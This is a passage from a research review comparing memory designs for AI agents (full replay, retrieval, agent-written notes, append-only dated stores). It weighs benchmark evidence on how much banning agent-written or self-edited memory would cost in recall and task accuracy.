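Mem0 changed several other things in the same release, so these results are weaker evidence against editing than they seem. The new version combines search by meaning with keyword search, and it links entries that mention the same person or place. It also stores what the assistant says, such as "I've booked your flight for March 3", which the old version often ignored. On LongMemEval questions about the assistant's own statements, accuracy rose from 46% to 98%. These make up 56 of the 500 questions, so they account for about 6 of the 26.6 points gained. The scores also come from Mem0's paid platform, which has optimizations that the open-source version lacks.

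To isolate the effect of editing, Bao and colleagues ran an earlier version of Mem0 on LoCoMo twice, once as designed and once with every update turned into an addition and every deletion ignored. Accuracy rose from 67.4% with editing to 69.4% without it, and no question type got worse. If the same holds for the paid platform, removing editing accounts for only about two of the 21 points Mem0 gained on LoCoMo.

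But Mem0 had rarely edited anything. Only 4.4% of its roughly 34,000 decisions on LoCoMo were updates or deletions, and fewer than half of those changed any stored text. The experiment shows that Mem0's edits were not worth making, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that edits often and well.

### What better search can do

If editing made so little difference, most of Mem0's improvement probably came from what it stored and how it searched. To test how well search works alone, Bao and colleagues built RAW-RAG, a system in which no model writes to the store. It splits a transcript into overlapping pieces of 256 tokens and uses embeddings to find the 128 pieces closest to the question. A second model then scores each of these for relevance and keeps the best 15.

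RAW-RAG scored 89.1% on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini. The best search that Chhikara and colleagues tried, which returned only two such pieces, scored 61% with the same model. Some of the difference comes from how the model worded its answers. When Bao and colleagues told the model to give the shortest possible answer, as in the Mem0 test, RAW-RAG scored 85.8%, which is still about 25 points higher than that search and well above the 72.9% for full replay.

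RAW-RAG beat every memory system in the comparison in six of seven combinations of benchmark and model, by 0.1 to 5.5 points. In the seventh, it lost by 1.5 points to MemMachine, which, like RAW-RAG, keeps the original conversations. Many of the other systems' scores came from earlier papers, so the smaller leads may not mean much.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* They used one model, Qwen3-30B, both to build six memory systems and to answer the questions, and compared the results with searches of the original messages. In the first test, each memory system kept its own search method. In the second, every system used the same search method, and the answering model could read at most 1,000 tokens. The table gives the best result of each kind.

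| Test | Benchmark | Best memory system | Best search of original messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems' own settings | LongMemEval-S | 64.0% | 78.0% |
| Systems' own settings | BEAM-100K | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Same search, 1,000 tokens | LongMemEval-S | 69.0% | 73.2% |
| Same search, 1,000 tokens | BEAM-100K | 54.4% | 57.7% |

The memory systems did better on LongMemEval-S when the answering model could read only about 200 tokens or was very small. They were also better at identifying unanswerable questions, scoring up to 76% on them in BEAM-100K, compared with 61% for search. But that result is based on only 40 questions, and a system that stores less may simply answer "I don't know" more often.

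However, most of these systems write to memory by a fixed procedure, so the comparison does not cover an agent that decides for itself what to write.

### SOMEM

Fu and colleagues tested such an agent in November 2026. Their system, SOMEM, lets a model organize its memory in ordinary text documents. It works as follows:

1. The software saves every new message in an archive that the agent cannot change.
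2. The agent writes topic documents based on the archive and revises them as it learns more. It chooses the headings and groupings, and gives each statement a date and a link to the original messages.
3. The agent copies lasting preferences and other frequently needed facts into a short core file, which the model sees with every question.
4. Ordinary code rejects edits with broken links or other faults. It then uses the accepted documents to build a timeline, an index of links and a list of recent entries.
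5. When a question arrives, the agent can search and read all of this but cannot write.

Fu and colleagues compared SOMEM with full replay and six other memory systems: A-Mem, Mem0, MemoryOS, Nemori, LightMem and E-mem. Every system used GPT-6 Luna for both writing and answering.

| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOMEM | 89.0% | 76.5% | 54.0% |
| Best of the six other memory systems | 86.3% | 74.5% | 50.5% |
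| Mem0 | 80.3% | 72.8% | 49.0% |
| Full replay | 84.2% | 65.8% | 50.9% |

SOMEM came first on all three, but the main comparison did not include a good search of the original messages. Fu and colleagues filled that gap for LoCoMo with a second experiment, in which they left the finished memory unchanged and hid parts of it from the answering agent. The agent scored 89.0% with everything available, 86.0% with only the archive, and 80.3% with only the material derived from the archive.

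The agent scored 2.9 points higher with both its documents and the archive than with the archive alone (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 5.0), and 8.6 points higher than with the documents alone. The documents helped most with questions that combine several facts, where they raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. Removing the core file, the timeline, the link index or the list of recent entries changed the overall score by at most 1.3 points, which could be chance.

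This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much agent-written notes improve recall, because the model, the questions and the search tools stayed the same. Banning all writing by models would have lowered the score here by about three points, but a rule that allowed a separate curator would not have lowered it, since the answering agent never needed to write.

The documents were expensive, though. Running SOMEM on LoCoMo cost $230 at list prices, including $119 to build the memory for ten conversations, while Mem0 cost less than $7. Discounts for repeated text would reduce SOMEM's total to $96. At the same list prices, giving the model the full conversation with each of the 1,540 questions would cost roughly $26 to $40. The documents also lengthened the agent's final request for each question, which averaged 18,600 tokens with the full memory and 4,700 with only the archive.

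A developer could probably gain more by spending the money on a better model. When Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-6 Luna with DeepSeek V4 Flash for both writing and answering, SOMEM's score rose by 3.8 points on LoCoMo and by 13.7 on LongMemEval-S. With equal budgets, a ban on writing could therefore lower scores by less than three points, or not at all.

Other studies disagree about whether notes help a model once the search has found the right material. *BioMem* (2026) tested a model on 325 questions about medical conversations. When A-Mem retrieved all the relevant evidence, the model answered 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 70% when plain search did. But the two systems found all the evidence for different questions, and A-Mem's may have been easier. Bao and colleagues got the opposite result on a broader set of memory tests. When they had GPT-4o-mini summarize each piece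 of a transcript and stored the summary next to the original, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.5%.

### Longer histories

Performance drops most with full replay as histories grow. With GPT-6 Luna, full replay was about 5 points behind SOMEM on LoCoMo and almost 11 behind on LongMemEval-S, where histories are several times longer. The smaller model that Zhou, Wang and colleagues used did far worse with full replay, answering only 22% of LongMemEval-S questions correctly when it had up to 100,000 tokens of history, compared with 78% when it had only ten messages picked out by a search.

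Search loses much less accuracy as the history gets longer. With GPT-5-mini, ReFind scored 93.2% on a subset of LongMemEval-S and 89.3% on a subset of the much longer M version. Scores varied by several points between runs, so the drop may be due to chance.

There is much less evidence for histories of a million tokens or more. Mem0's add-only version scored 64.1% on BEAM with 1 million tokens and 48.6% with 10 million. The decline was very uneven:

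| Ability | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Following preferences | 88.3% | 90.4% |
| Keeping up with changed facts | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Resolving contradictions | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Combining several sessions | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Ordering events | 53.6% | 20.2% |
| Reasoning about time | 61.8% | 16.3% |

Mem0 attributes the decline to search, because a very long history contains many similar entries and the software can't always pick the right one. It adds that separate facts do not show how events relate over time. An agent that kept a running timeline might avoid both problems, since it would not have to find every event again for each question. Banning the agent from writing to its memory would rule out such a timeline, and so could make its answers worse.

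No one has shown that it does. SOMEM, which does build a timeline, scored 63.2% on the million-token version of BEAM with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Mem0 scored about the same, though the two tests used different setups. Fu and colleagues did not test the archive alone at one million tokens or run any test at 10 million.

For histories of up to about 100,000 tokens, banning agent-written memory seems to lower recall accuracy by zero to three points, as long as the agent has a complete record and good search tools. At a million tokens, a system that edits its memory and one that only adds to it get similar scores. The effect at 10 million tokens is unknown, but any loss is most likely to appear in questions that require connecting many separate events.

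## Keeping up with facts that change

Suppose the travel customer moves house twice. She tells the assistant in January that her home address is 12 Mill Lane, in May that it is 4 Harbour Street, and in October that it is 30 Station Road. In November she asks for a taxi from home to the airport. The assistant searches its log for her home address and gets all three messages. If nothing shows which is the latest, it may send the taxi to one of her old addresses.

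Better search by meaning would not solve this, because old and new versions of a fact use almost the same words. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared the embeddings of 98 pairs of statements. The average similarity was 0.81 when the later statement contradicted the earlier one and 0.80 when it repeated it. Software that relies on similarity therefore can't distinguish corrections from repetitions.

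### MERIT

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured how often agents make this kind of mistake. Their benchmark, MERIT, requires agents to act on remembered facts with tools, not just answer questions about them. The tasks cover customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. Episodes come in groups of four to six, and a group about a refund might go like this:

1. A customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer tells the agent not to pay it yet.
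2. In a later episode, the customer changes the amount.
3. In another episode, the customer asks for the refund without repeating the amount.

The agent succeeds only if it pays the latest amount, which a program checks in the database.

This test works only if the agent can't find the amount anywhere except in memory. When the software generates a task, it checks that the amount doesn't appear in the final episode's inputs or the starting database. Mishra and Mishra also required the agent to produce the correct result during the final episode, because some agents in early runs had paid refunds too soon and the later episodes were then counted as successes. Agents with no memory scored between 0% and 5% on revised facts, so the safeguards seem to work.

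The study covers 23,440 scored episodes, including a pilot of 9,940. The main experiment used three models from 2025 as the acting agent. The table shows their success rates on revised facts as a range across the three kinds of work.

| Memory | What the agent sees after a revision | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | All earlier transcripts, in order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
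| Retrieval by embedding | Matching passages, old and new | 30–95% | 45–70% | 37–70% |
| Summary, rewritten after each episode | Usually only the new value | 100% | 90–100% | 80–100% |
| Fact store that overwrites | Usually only the new value | 70–100% | 90–100% | 90–93% |

Averaged over the three kinds of work, agents using the rewritten summary beat agents using retrieval by 44 points with GPT-4.1-mini (95% interval 36 to 53), 38 points with GPT-4.1 (23 to 53) and 28 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 (15 to 43). The fact store also beat retrieval with every model. Retrieval's scores also varied widely between runs of the same setup. On customer support, three runs with GPT-4.1-mini scored 45%, 90% and 75%.

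The agent often failed to use the right value even when the search found it. In the pilot, the search returned the latest value in 55 episodes with revised facts, and the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Mishra and Mishra also gave the agent both the fact store and the search results. This hybrid did worse than the fact store alone in all three kinds of work, because the search brought back old values that the fact store had removed. A developer who keeps an archive next to a set of notes, as SOMEM does, could run into the same problem.

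Retrieval still did worse than the other methods with a newer model. With Claude Sonnet 5, on customer support only, retrieval scored 75%, while full replay, the summary and the fact store all scored 100%. The 25-point gap has an interval of 10 to 40 points.

Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, scored only 75% even with full replay, although its memory was working. It quoted the revised refund but declined to pay it and asked for a supervisor to confirm, because the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claim. Mishra and Mishra consider this arguably correct, since a customer who raises the refund amount over several chats looks much like a fraudster. A record of who had approved the change might have resolved the doubt, and a log that the agent cannot edit would be better evidence of that approval than the agent's own notes.

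### Who has to settle the current version

All these tests required deciding which version of the fact was current. With the summary and the fact store, a model decided while writing, and the old value usually disappeared. With full replay, the acting agent worked it out from the order of the transcripts. With retrieval, the acting agent also had to decide, but it had no dates to go by.

However, the agent doing the task never wrote to any of the memory stores. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the summaries and facts in a separate step, even when the agent was GPT-4.1 or a Claude model. Every design in the experiment would therefore have complied with a ban on self-editing. Since full replay scored 100%, an agent that edited its own memory could have improved on these designs only by costing less.

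A stricter rule that stopped any model from overwriting an entry would have mattered more. It would have ruled out the summary and the fact store, leaving only retrieval, which often failed, and full replay, which cost more.

MERIT did not test self-editing, and there is little direct evidence on how well agents do it when facts change. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a test by Patel in which a model maintained its own memory of limited size. On LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, it scored 15 points lower than a model that saw the full history. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 28% as the conversations grew 24 times longer. The test covered only one system, but the results do not suggest that an agent keeps facts up to date better than a separate writer would.

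### What full replay costs

Mishra and Mishra counted every model call, including those that wrote to memory. These are the costs per episode for the simplest customer-support tasks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent:

| Memory | Cost per episode |
|---|---|
| None | $0.00046 |
| Fact store | $0.00066 |
| Retrieval | $0.00073 |
| Rewritten summary | $0.00095 |
| Fact store and retrieval | $0.00111 |
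| Full replay | $0.00126 |

Full replay costs the most because the model rereads everything each time. Mishra and Mishra compared value for money by dividing the gain in success rate by the extra cost over having no memory. The best design for each kind of work gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much gain per extra dollar as full replay.

However, full replay costs only $0.0006 more per episode than the fact store. With GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded on 100% of tasks with revised facts, while the fact store averaged 91%. If the cost difference is about the same on those tasks, each additional success costs less than a cent. A company that loses more than that on a wrong refund should prefer full replay.

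This holds only for short histories, such as MERIT's groups of at most six episodes. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) used LongMemEval histories of about 108,000 tokens, where full replay with GPT-4.1-mini cost $0.0435 per question. Its memory system cost $0.0495 to build for each history and then $0.0021 per question, so it was cheaper than full replay from the second question on. Discounts for repeated text would increase the number of questions needed to break even.

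Full replay can also become less accurate as old values pile up. Islam and colleagues simulated 540 days of work by coding agents, with facts such as which database a service uses. As the history grew from about 600 to 4,400 tokens, the accuracy of full replay fell from 89% to 71%. Even the longer history is short for a context window, so the number of conflicting versions probably caused the drop, rather than the amount of text.

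### What systems do when they may edit

A memory system that is allowed to edit its entries may seldom do so. *MINTEVAL* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on records that change repeatedly, including the revision histories of Wikipedia articles and code projects. The histories average 139,000 tokens and run to 1.8 million. Two of the systems, AtomMem and Mem-α, use models trained to choose between inserting, modifying and deleting entries. Insertions made up 87.6% of AtomMem's operations and 65.9% of Mem-α's. Only 3.7% of AtomMem's operations modified an existing entry, and Mem-α almost never deleted one.

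Lee and colleagues think the systems often failed to recognize a revision as a change to something they had already stored. The systems processed large blocks of text in which only a few words might have changed, so they saved the revision as new information. A ban on overwriting would have affected few of AtomMem's operations, but counting those operations doesn't show how useful they were.

The results on Wikipedia articles show how overwriting can help and hurt. Some questions are about the current version of an article, and others are about an earlier one.

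| System | Current version | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 36.7% | 30.2% |
| AtomMem | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Mem-α | 49.9% | 20.6% |
| MemAgent | 54.2% | 28.8% |

Mem-α and MemAgent, which rewrite more of their memory, did much better than search on questions about current versions but no better on questions about earlier ones. MemAgent had an unusual advantage because it is given the question before it takes notes, but it would have to reread the history for each new question. On code projects, neither system did better than search on questions about the current version. Search and MemAgent each answered 82% of them, and Mem-α answered 72%.

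All three memory systems used fairly small models, of 4 to 14 billion parameters, to write their notes. A larger context window may help more than any of these systems. When Lee and colleagues gave the whole history to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which can read a million tokens, it scored over 80% on questions about a single fact, well ahead of every memory system.

The June 2026 comparison by Zhou and colleagues included LongMemEval's questions about changed facts. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the exact wording of the reference answer, which kept all the scores low:

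| System | Changed facts |
|---|---|
| Zep | 44.4% |
| Cognee | 37.8% |
| Full replay | 20.0% |
| Embedding search | 20.0% |
| Letta | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 15.6% |
| LightMem | 15.6% |

Letta, the system here whose agent edits its own memory, scored slightly lower than plain search. The two leaders, Zep and Cognee, store facts as a graph and keep dated versions of them. Dated records therefore seem to work better than overwriting, although LightMem also keeps dated entries and tied for last in this group. Every score is a multiple of 1/45, which suggests the test had only 45 questions. Zep and Cognee were also slow, taking 155 and 117 seconds per query when Zhou and colleagues included the time to build the memory.

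Zep's lead does not hold on every test. On FactConsolidation, a set of questions about facts that later statements replace, Zep scored 7% and Mem0 scored 18%, according to figures that *Ground Truth First* cites.

### Dated entries that nobody overwrites

The obvious repair is to keep every version, date it, and link each old entry to its replacement. The travel assistant would then see that Harbour Street replaced Mill Lane in May and Station Road replaced Harbour Street in October. The record would stay complete, which matters for DeChant's goal of monitoring what an agent has done. *MoM (2026)* adds that a system that overwrites old entries cannot recover from a wrong update.

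A strict append-only rule forbids even a change to an old entry's status, but software can work out the status when it reads the store. Song, Zhuang and Shi (2026), in *TEM*, group facts that share a subject and a relation, such as "customer" and "lives at". An entry f from session τ(f) counts as historical if its group g contains a later one:

h(f) = 1 if τ(f) < max τ(g), and otherwise 0

The software adds the word "historical" to every entry with h = 1 before passing it to the model. The software checks the whole group, so it labels an old address correctly even when the search misses the new one.

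Song and colleagues tested this on 420 questions about 60 invented people who changed homes, jobs and favorite drinks. They compared it with a store that overwrites old entries and with one that keeps the same entries in the same order but without labels.

| Answering model | Overwriting | All versions, no labels | All versions, labeled | Full replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 20% | 76% | 50% |
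| Qwen3.5 4B | 30% | 48% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 41% | 75% | 92% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35% | 55% | 97% | 66% |

The labels alone added between 17 and 56 points. The comparison with overwriting is less fair, because 240 of the questions are about the past, and a store that keeps only the latest values lacks the answers to most of them. The best overwriting score is close to the highest possible, since 43% of the questions are about the present. On LoCoMo, where few questions depend on a replaced fact, the labels made almost no difference.

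Dates or serial numbers without such labels help less. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the four included the newest version of a fact but no older one, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version reduced accuracy to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for Qwen3-14B. In every error, the model gave the outdated value. The test may exaggerate the problem, since the outdated values often matched real-world knowledge and the new ones contradicted it.

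It is safer to keep outdated entries in the store but hide them from the model. Yadav, who develops a memory product called MemStrata, tested a fixed rule that does this. If a new fact has the same subject and relation as an old one but a different value, the program marks the old one as replaced, without using a language model, and ordinary searches no longer return it. On four sets of questions about changing software, MemStrata scored between 95% and 100%, while retrieval scored between 20% and 47%. With the rule switched off, MemStrata's average fell from 99% to 33%. Each set had only 20 to 30 scenarios, written from templates that suit such a rule.

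In *Ground Truth First*, the model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly using a store with explicit links between versions, and 79 using one that kept the history in ordinary prose. The linked store did worse because the software showed the model the replaced values along with the current ones.

Real conversations are harder to handle than templated ones because a model first has to extract the facts. In LEDGER, a model reads each session and proposes facts, but a fixed program decides which become current. The program rejects any value that does not appear in the original message. It also ranks sources. A user's statement or a tool's output can replace any value, a document can't override what the user said, and the agent's own statements can never set or change a value. The store keeps old values along with the dates when they applied. Users can still have facts deleted, so the design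 fits DeChant's principles on deleting and editing memories.

On 30 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, all with GPT-4.1-mini, the results were:

| Memory | Changed facts |
|---|---|
| Full replay | 90% |
| LEDGER with a search of the original messages | 87% |
| Mem0, a version that still overwrites | 83% |
| Search of the original messages | 73% |
| LEDGER alone | 60% |

The combination closed 14 points of the 17-point gap between plain search and full replay, while giving the model about 1% as much text as full replay. It also did at least as well as overwriting. The test had 30 questions, so 14 points is only four answers, and the exact share of the gap closed is uncertain. The low score for LEDGER alone shows that the extraction step misses a lot.

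In Islam and colleagues' simulated coding work, LEDGER with search scored 91% on data they had not used in development, compared with 83% for full replay and 66% for Mem0. Part of that lead comes from the source ranking, which made answers more accurate by restricting the agent: outdated documents and the agent's own guesses could not replace what users had said. But Islam and colleagues wrote the workload with the same ranking in mind, so the results cannot show that the ranking is right. For example, the ranking would keep a user's old remark over a new, correct document.

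When agents can't overwrite their memory, dated entries seem to recover most of what retrieval loses on changed facts, provided that the software also labels or hides the old versions. Another option is to resolve conflicts only when someone asks a question. *APEX-MEM*, by Banerjee, Moshtaghi and colleagues, describes an append-only store in which a search agent does this.

These fixed rules assume that each fact has one current value and that people announce changes when they happen. But a customer may like both aisle and window seats, or mention in October that she moved in August. *STALE* (2026) examines changes that people never state directly. If the customer remarks that she now walks to the office in Porto, her Lisbon address is probably out of date, but a program that compares addresses would miss this because she hasn't given a new one, so a model has to infer the change. The acting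 agent could do that during the conversation, but a separate model reading the transcript afterward would see the same remark and could add a dated note without changing the old entry.

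## Notes kept during one long task

Suppose the travel assistant has to book a tour for a choir of 40 people through 12 cities. It may open hundreds of web pages before it finishes, and every page adds text to its context window. *AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang et al., 2026) measured this growth on test versions of shopping, forum and map websites. By step 30, an agent that kept every page in its context was reading about 90,000 tokens per step. At about 3,000 new tokens a step, even a million-token window would fill up after about 330 steps. Because the model rereads the history at every step, a task with twice as many steps requires about four times as much reading.

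To keep working, an agent must therefore compress or set aside some of what it has read. Anthropic offers developers three ways to do this. Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary. Clearing removes old tool results that the agent could fetch again, such as a page of hotel prices, but keeps a record that the agent asked for them. The memory tool lets the agent save notes in a folder of files.

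Unlike an agent saving memory for later tasks, an agent taking notes during one task already knows its goal, so it can write down only what serves that goal. Much of what it needs is useful only for a short time, such as which hotels it has tried and which booking forms rejected a group of 40. Once the agent has booked the tour, the software can delete the notes.

### AtomMem

Huo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomMem*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to manage its own notes while it reads. In their main tests, the model has to answer questions about a long text in which most of the documents are irrelevant:

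1. The software shows the model the questions and one block of about 4,000 tokens.
2. The model also sees its scratchpad, a running summary that it rewrites as it goes, and up to six entries from a searchable store.
3. It can create, update or delete entries in the store. It can also issue a read command, which sets the search for the next step.
4. After the last block, it answers from its notes alone.

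Huo and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to success. The model attempted each task 16 times and was rewarded only for a correct final answer, so it had to learn for itself which notes were useful. They trained it on texts of about 28,000 tokens and tested it on texts of up to 112,000. In two further tests, it searched the web with up to 40 tool calls per task.

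| Design | Six document tests | Two web tests | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 48.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| Everything in the context window | 52.5 | 26.4 | 46.0 |
| A-Mem | 58.7 | 29.6 | 51.4 |
| AtomMem before training | 53.6 | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| MemAgent, trained | 61.7 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| AtomMem, trained | 64.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |

After training, AtomMem scored almost 13 points higher than a model that read the whole text in its context window. But Huo and colleagues trained only AtomMem and MemAgent, and the model that read the whole text might also have improved with training. Before training, AtomMem was only one point ahead on documents, so most of its later lead there came from training. On the web tests, it was already 14 points ahead before training.

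Huo and colleagues disabled the operations one at a time to find out which mattered. Removing updates lowered accuracy by 4.9 to 7.2 points on three sets of questions, while removing deletions lowered it by only 0.2 to 1.3. They attribute the small effect of deletion to the type of task, in which documents mostly add facts and seldom contradict each other. When they limited the store to 20 entries and retrained the model, it updated and deleted much more often.

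The loss from removing updates may be overstated. Huo and colleagues do not mention retraining the model without updates, although they describe training two other reduced versions from scratch. They probably disabled a command the model had learned to rely on, which was also the problem in the SWE-MeM experiment. They had also prompted the model to update entries more often instead of only adding new ones. In one of their examples, the model used an update to replace an entry it no longer needed with the conclusion it had reached. A model trained under an append-only rule could have added the conclusion as a new entry.

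In another respect, the test may understate the loss, because it seems to have covered only the searchable store. The model could presumably still rewrite its scratchpad, which a strict append-only rule would also forbid.

The skill also seems to depend on the kind of task. Lee and colleagues tested the trained AtomMem model on their records of changing facts, where it had to take notes before it knew the questions. It averaged 22.1%, compared with 29.5% for retrieval and 21.0% for a model given as much of the history as fit in its context window.

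### Editing compared with setting aside

Other trained systems give more clues about whether an agent has to change its notes or only needs somewhere to put them. In *Agentic Memory*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) built AgeMem, which can add, update and delete stored entries and summarize or filter its context window. They trained it in three stages. First, the model saw useful facts in casual conversation and could store them. The software then cleared the model's context and showed it distracting messages. Finally, the model got a question that depended on the earlier facts.

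Without memory, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.4 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. With AgeMem's tools it scored 45.4 before training and 54.4 after. The untrained model made almost no updates or deletions, so its seven-point gain did not come from editing stored entries. The trained model averaged 1.64 additions, 0.13 updates and 0.08 deletions per task, even though the reward included a bonus for useful updates and deletions. These few edits may have contributed to the nine points gained through training, but the experiments on AgeMem's components added tools in groups, so they cannot isolate the effect of the edits. AgeMem's training carried over to new kinds of task, unlike AtomMem's. Yu and colleagues trained the model only on HotpotQA, but its average score on four other tests, mostly simulated worlds and games, also rose.

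Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MEMEX(RL)*, went further and gave their agent, Memex, no command for updating or deleting records. When its context grows too long, Memex writes a short summary of its progress and moves the details to an archive. Each archived record has a label, which the summary lists with a brief description. The agent can write a record in its own words or mark a passage for the software to copy exactly. To see a record again, it requests the record by its label and gets back the stored text. In one example, while fixing a bug in a mathematics program, the agent replaced about 5,400 tokens of searches and code excerpts with a summary of about 300.

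Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to use this archive in a text-based game about household chores. Its success rate rose from 24.2% to 85.6%, and its peak working context fell from about 16,900 tokens to 9,600. It learned to compress about three times per game instead of six or seven, and to look up records six or seven times instead of once.

These figures compare the agent before and after training, and Wang and colleagues did not test an agent that overwrites its notes. They also changed the game to make the archive necessary, letting the agent look around only once and cutting its summaries to 300 tokens. The result shows that an agent can do well without editing its archive, but not that editing would have been worse. Memex still rewrites its summary at each compression, so it isn't entirely append-only. The published algorithm would also replace a record if the agent used the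 same label twice, so a developer bound by an append-only rule would need to block that.

AMBER provides the fairest comparison because Savadikar and colleagues trained two agents using the same family of models and the same websites. After each action, one agent adds a note to a list that it sees in full at every later step, while the other, based on MemAgent, rewrites its whole memory. The table shows the average success rate over five runs.

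| Design | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the context window, untrained | 34.2% | 45.4% |
| Append-only notes, untrained | 21.8% | 35.8% |
| Overwritten notes, trained | 32.8% | 46.8% |
| Append-only notes, trained | 36.9% | 48.8% |

The append-only agent scored 4.1 points higher with the smaller model and 2.1 points higher with the larger one, though the 2.1-point difference could be chance. Training mattered a lot here too. Before training, the agents did much worse with notes than with the full history.

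The overwriting agent lost things it had written down correctly. One task asked which reviewers had praised a product's resistance to fingerprints. The agent noted a reviewer called Rachel, scrolled down, found a second one and dropped Rachel's name when it rewrote its memory. When a website rejected a command, the agent noted the error, but two steps later that note was still in its memory in only about a quarter of cases, and by the fifth step in fewer than 1%. The overwriting agent repeated a rejected command 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for the append-only agent.

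An agent can learn to overwrite more carefully. Savadikar and colleagues prepared better training examples, using a second model to penalize notes that left something out, and the overwriting agent's success rate rose to 35.6%. That is 1.3 points below the append-only agent's rate, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. They conclude that overwriting is harder to learn, not that it is less powerful.

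AMBER and AtomMem tested different kinds of editing, so their results don't necessarily conflict. AtomMem changes single entries and leaves the others alone, so it is less likely to lose a fact by accident. Nobody seems to have compared an agent trained to edit single entries with one trained only to add them, on the same tasks. The loss from an append-only rule within a task could therefore be anything from zero to about seven points, and the rule might even help.

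Researchers agree more that agents benefit when old material is compressed or deleted. In *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026), removing the step that compresses finished parts of a task lowered success by 7.3 points on web shopping and 6.7 on travel planning, and roughly doubled token use. But the benefit depends on what is deleted and when. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), agents' average score on 80 tasks rose from 0.63 to 0.72 out of 1 when all their old reasoning was deleted. Tool output is riskier to delete. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), one coding agent solved 14 fewer problems in a setting that deleted tool output. Deleting material immediately instead of after a delay significantly reduced the number of problems solved in 16 of 42 comparisons. Fixed rules in the software can handle such deletions, so a ban on agent-written notes need not prevent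 them.

### What the laboratories have measured

All the trained systems above use fairly small models, which may be worse at taking notes than the leading ones. Anthropic has published some results for its own models, though without much detail. In a test of complex searches, Anthropic found that clearing old tool results improved performance by 29%, or by 39% when combined with its memory tool. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have overrun the context window.

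If both percentages are relative to the same starting score, adding the memory tool improved performance by about 8% (1.39 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.08). Clearing, which needs no notes from the agent, accounted for most of the total gain. But AI Engineer, which organizes conferences for developers, points out in its notes on a talk about these tools that Anthropic gave no baseline score, scoring method or sample size. It is also unclear how much of the memory tool's gain depended on editing notes instead of only adding them.

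Stronger models may benefit more from notes, so a ban on writing them could hurt performance more as models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that access to a lasting folder of notes improved the model's play in Slay the Spire, a card game, three times as much as it had for Claude Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic published only the ratio and did not say whether the notes carried over between games. If they did, part of the benefit came from lessons learned in earlier games.

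An independent test of the sequel ran three agents on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, an agent with structured memory won six of ten games, while the two agents that kept a growing transcript each lost all five of their games. The agents came from different developers and probably differed in other ways, so memory may not explain all of the difference in results.

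The most useful figure would be one leading model's score with and without a notes directory, on tasks too long for its context window. System cards, the reports that laboratories publish with new models, do not seem to include it. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lists dozens of capability tests, none labeled as such a comparison. The card does describe a case in which Claude risked disrupting a meeting because it had not checked its memory, which contained a solution.

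### Rules within a task and between tasks

AtomMem's store is empty at the start of each task, so all its gains came from notes it used within that task. Wiping the notes after each task would therefore not have hurt its performance, but a ban on all writing would have stopped it from working at all.

The next table compares four possible rules on the tests with 200 documents. For each rule, it gives the best score that Huo and colleagues reported among the designs the rule would allow.

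| Rule | Best permitted design | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software wipes notes after each task | AtomMem | 77.8% | 67.5% | 55.1% |
| No model may update stored entries | AtomMem with updates disabled | 71.4% | 62.6% | 47.9% |
| Only a fixed procedure may write | A-Mem | 73.5% | 62.7% | 47.1% |
| No model may write | Retrieval or the full context window | 67.8% | 55.7% | 42.8% |

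A ban on all writing lowers the best score by 10 to 12 points, much less than the 40 to 52 points that AtomMem lost when Huo and colleagues removed both its scratchpad and its store. Without them, the model forgot each block of text as soon as the next one arrived. No developer would choose that design when search and long context windows are available. The true loss may be even smaller than 10 to 12 points, because nobody trained the permitted alternatives for the job.

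Letting only a fixed procedure write to memory lowered scores by 4 to 8 points here. It was also slow, with A-Mem taking 662 seconds per task and AtomMem 98. A separate curator that works during the task is more flexible. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a memory agent that watches another agent work, records facts, tool results and unfinished goals, and decides when to remind it of something. This approach scored 2.8 points higher on average than showing the acting agent all the notes at every step.

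Developers can also limit what an agent may set aside. In *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the acting agent chooses what to clear from its context and can get it back. Instructions from people always stay word for word, so the agent can't lose the customer's budget when it clears hotel prices.

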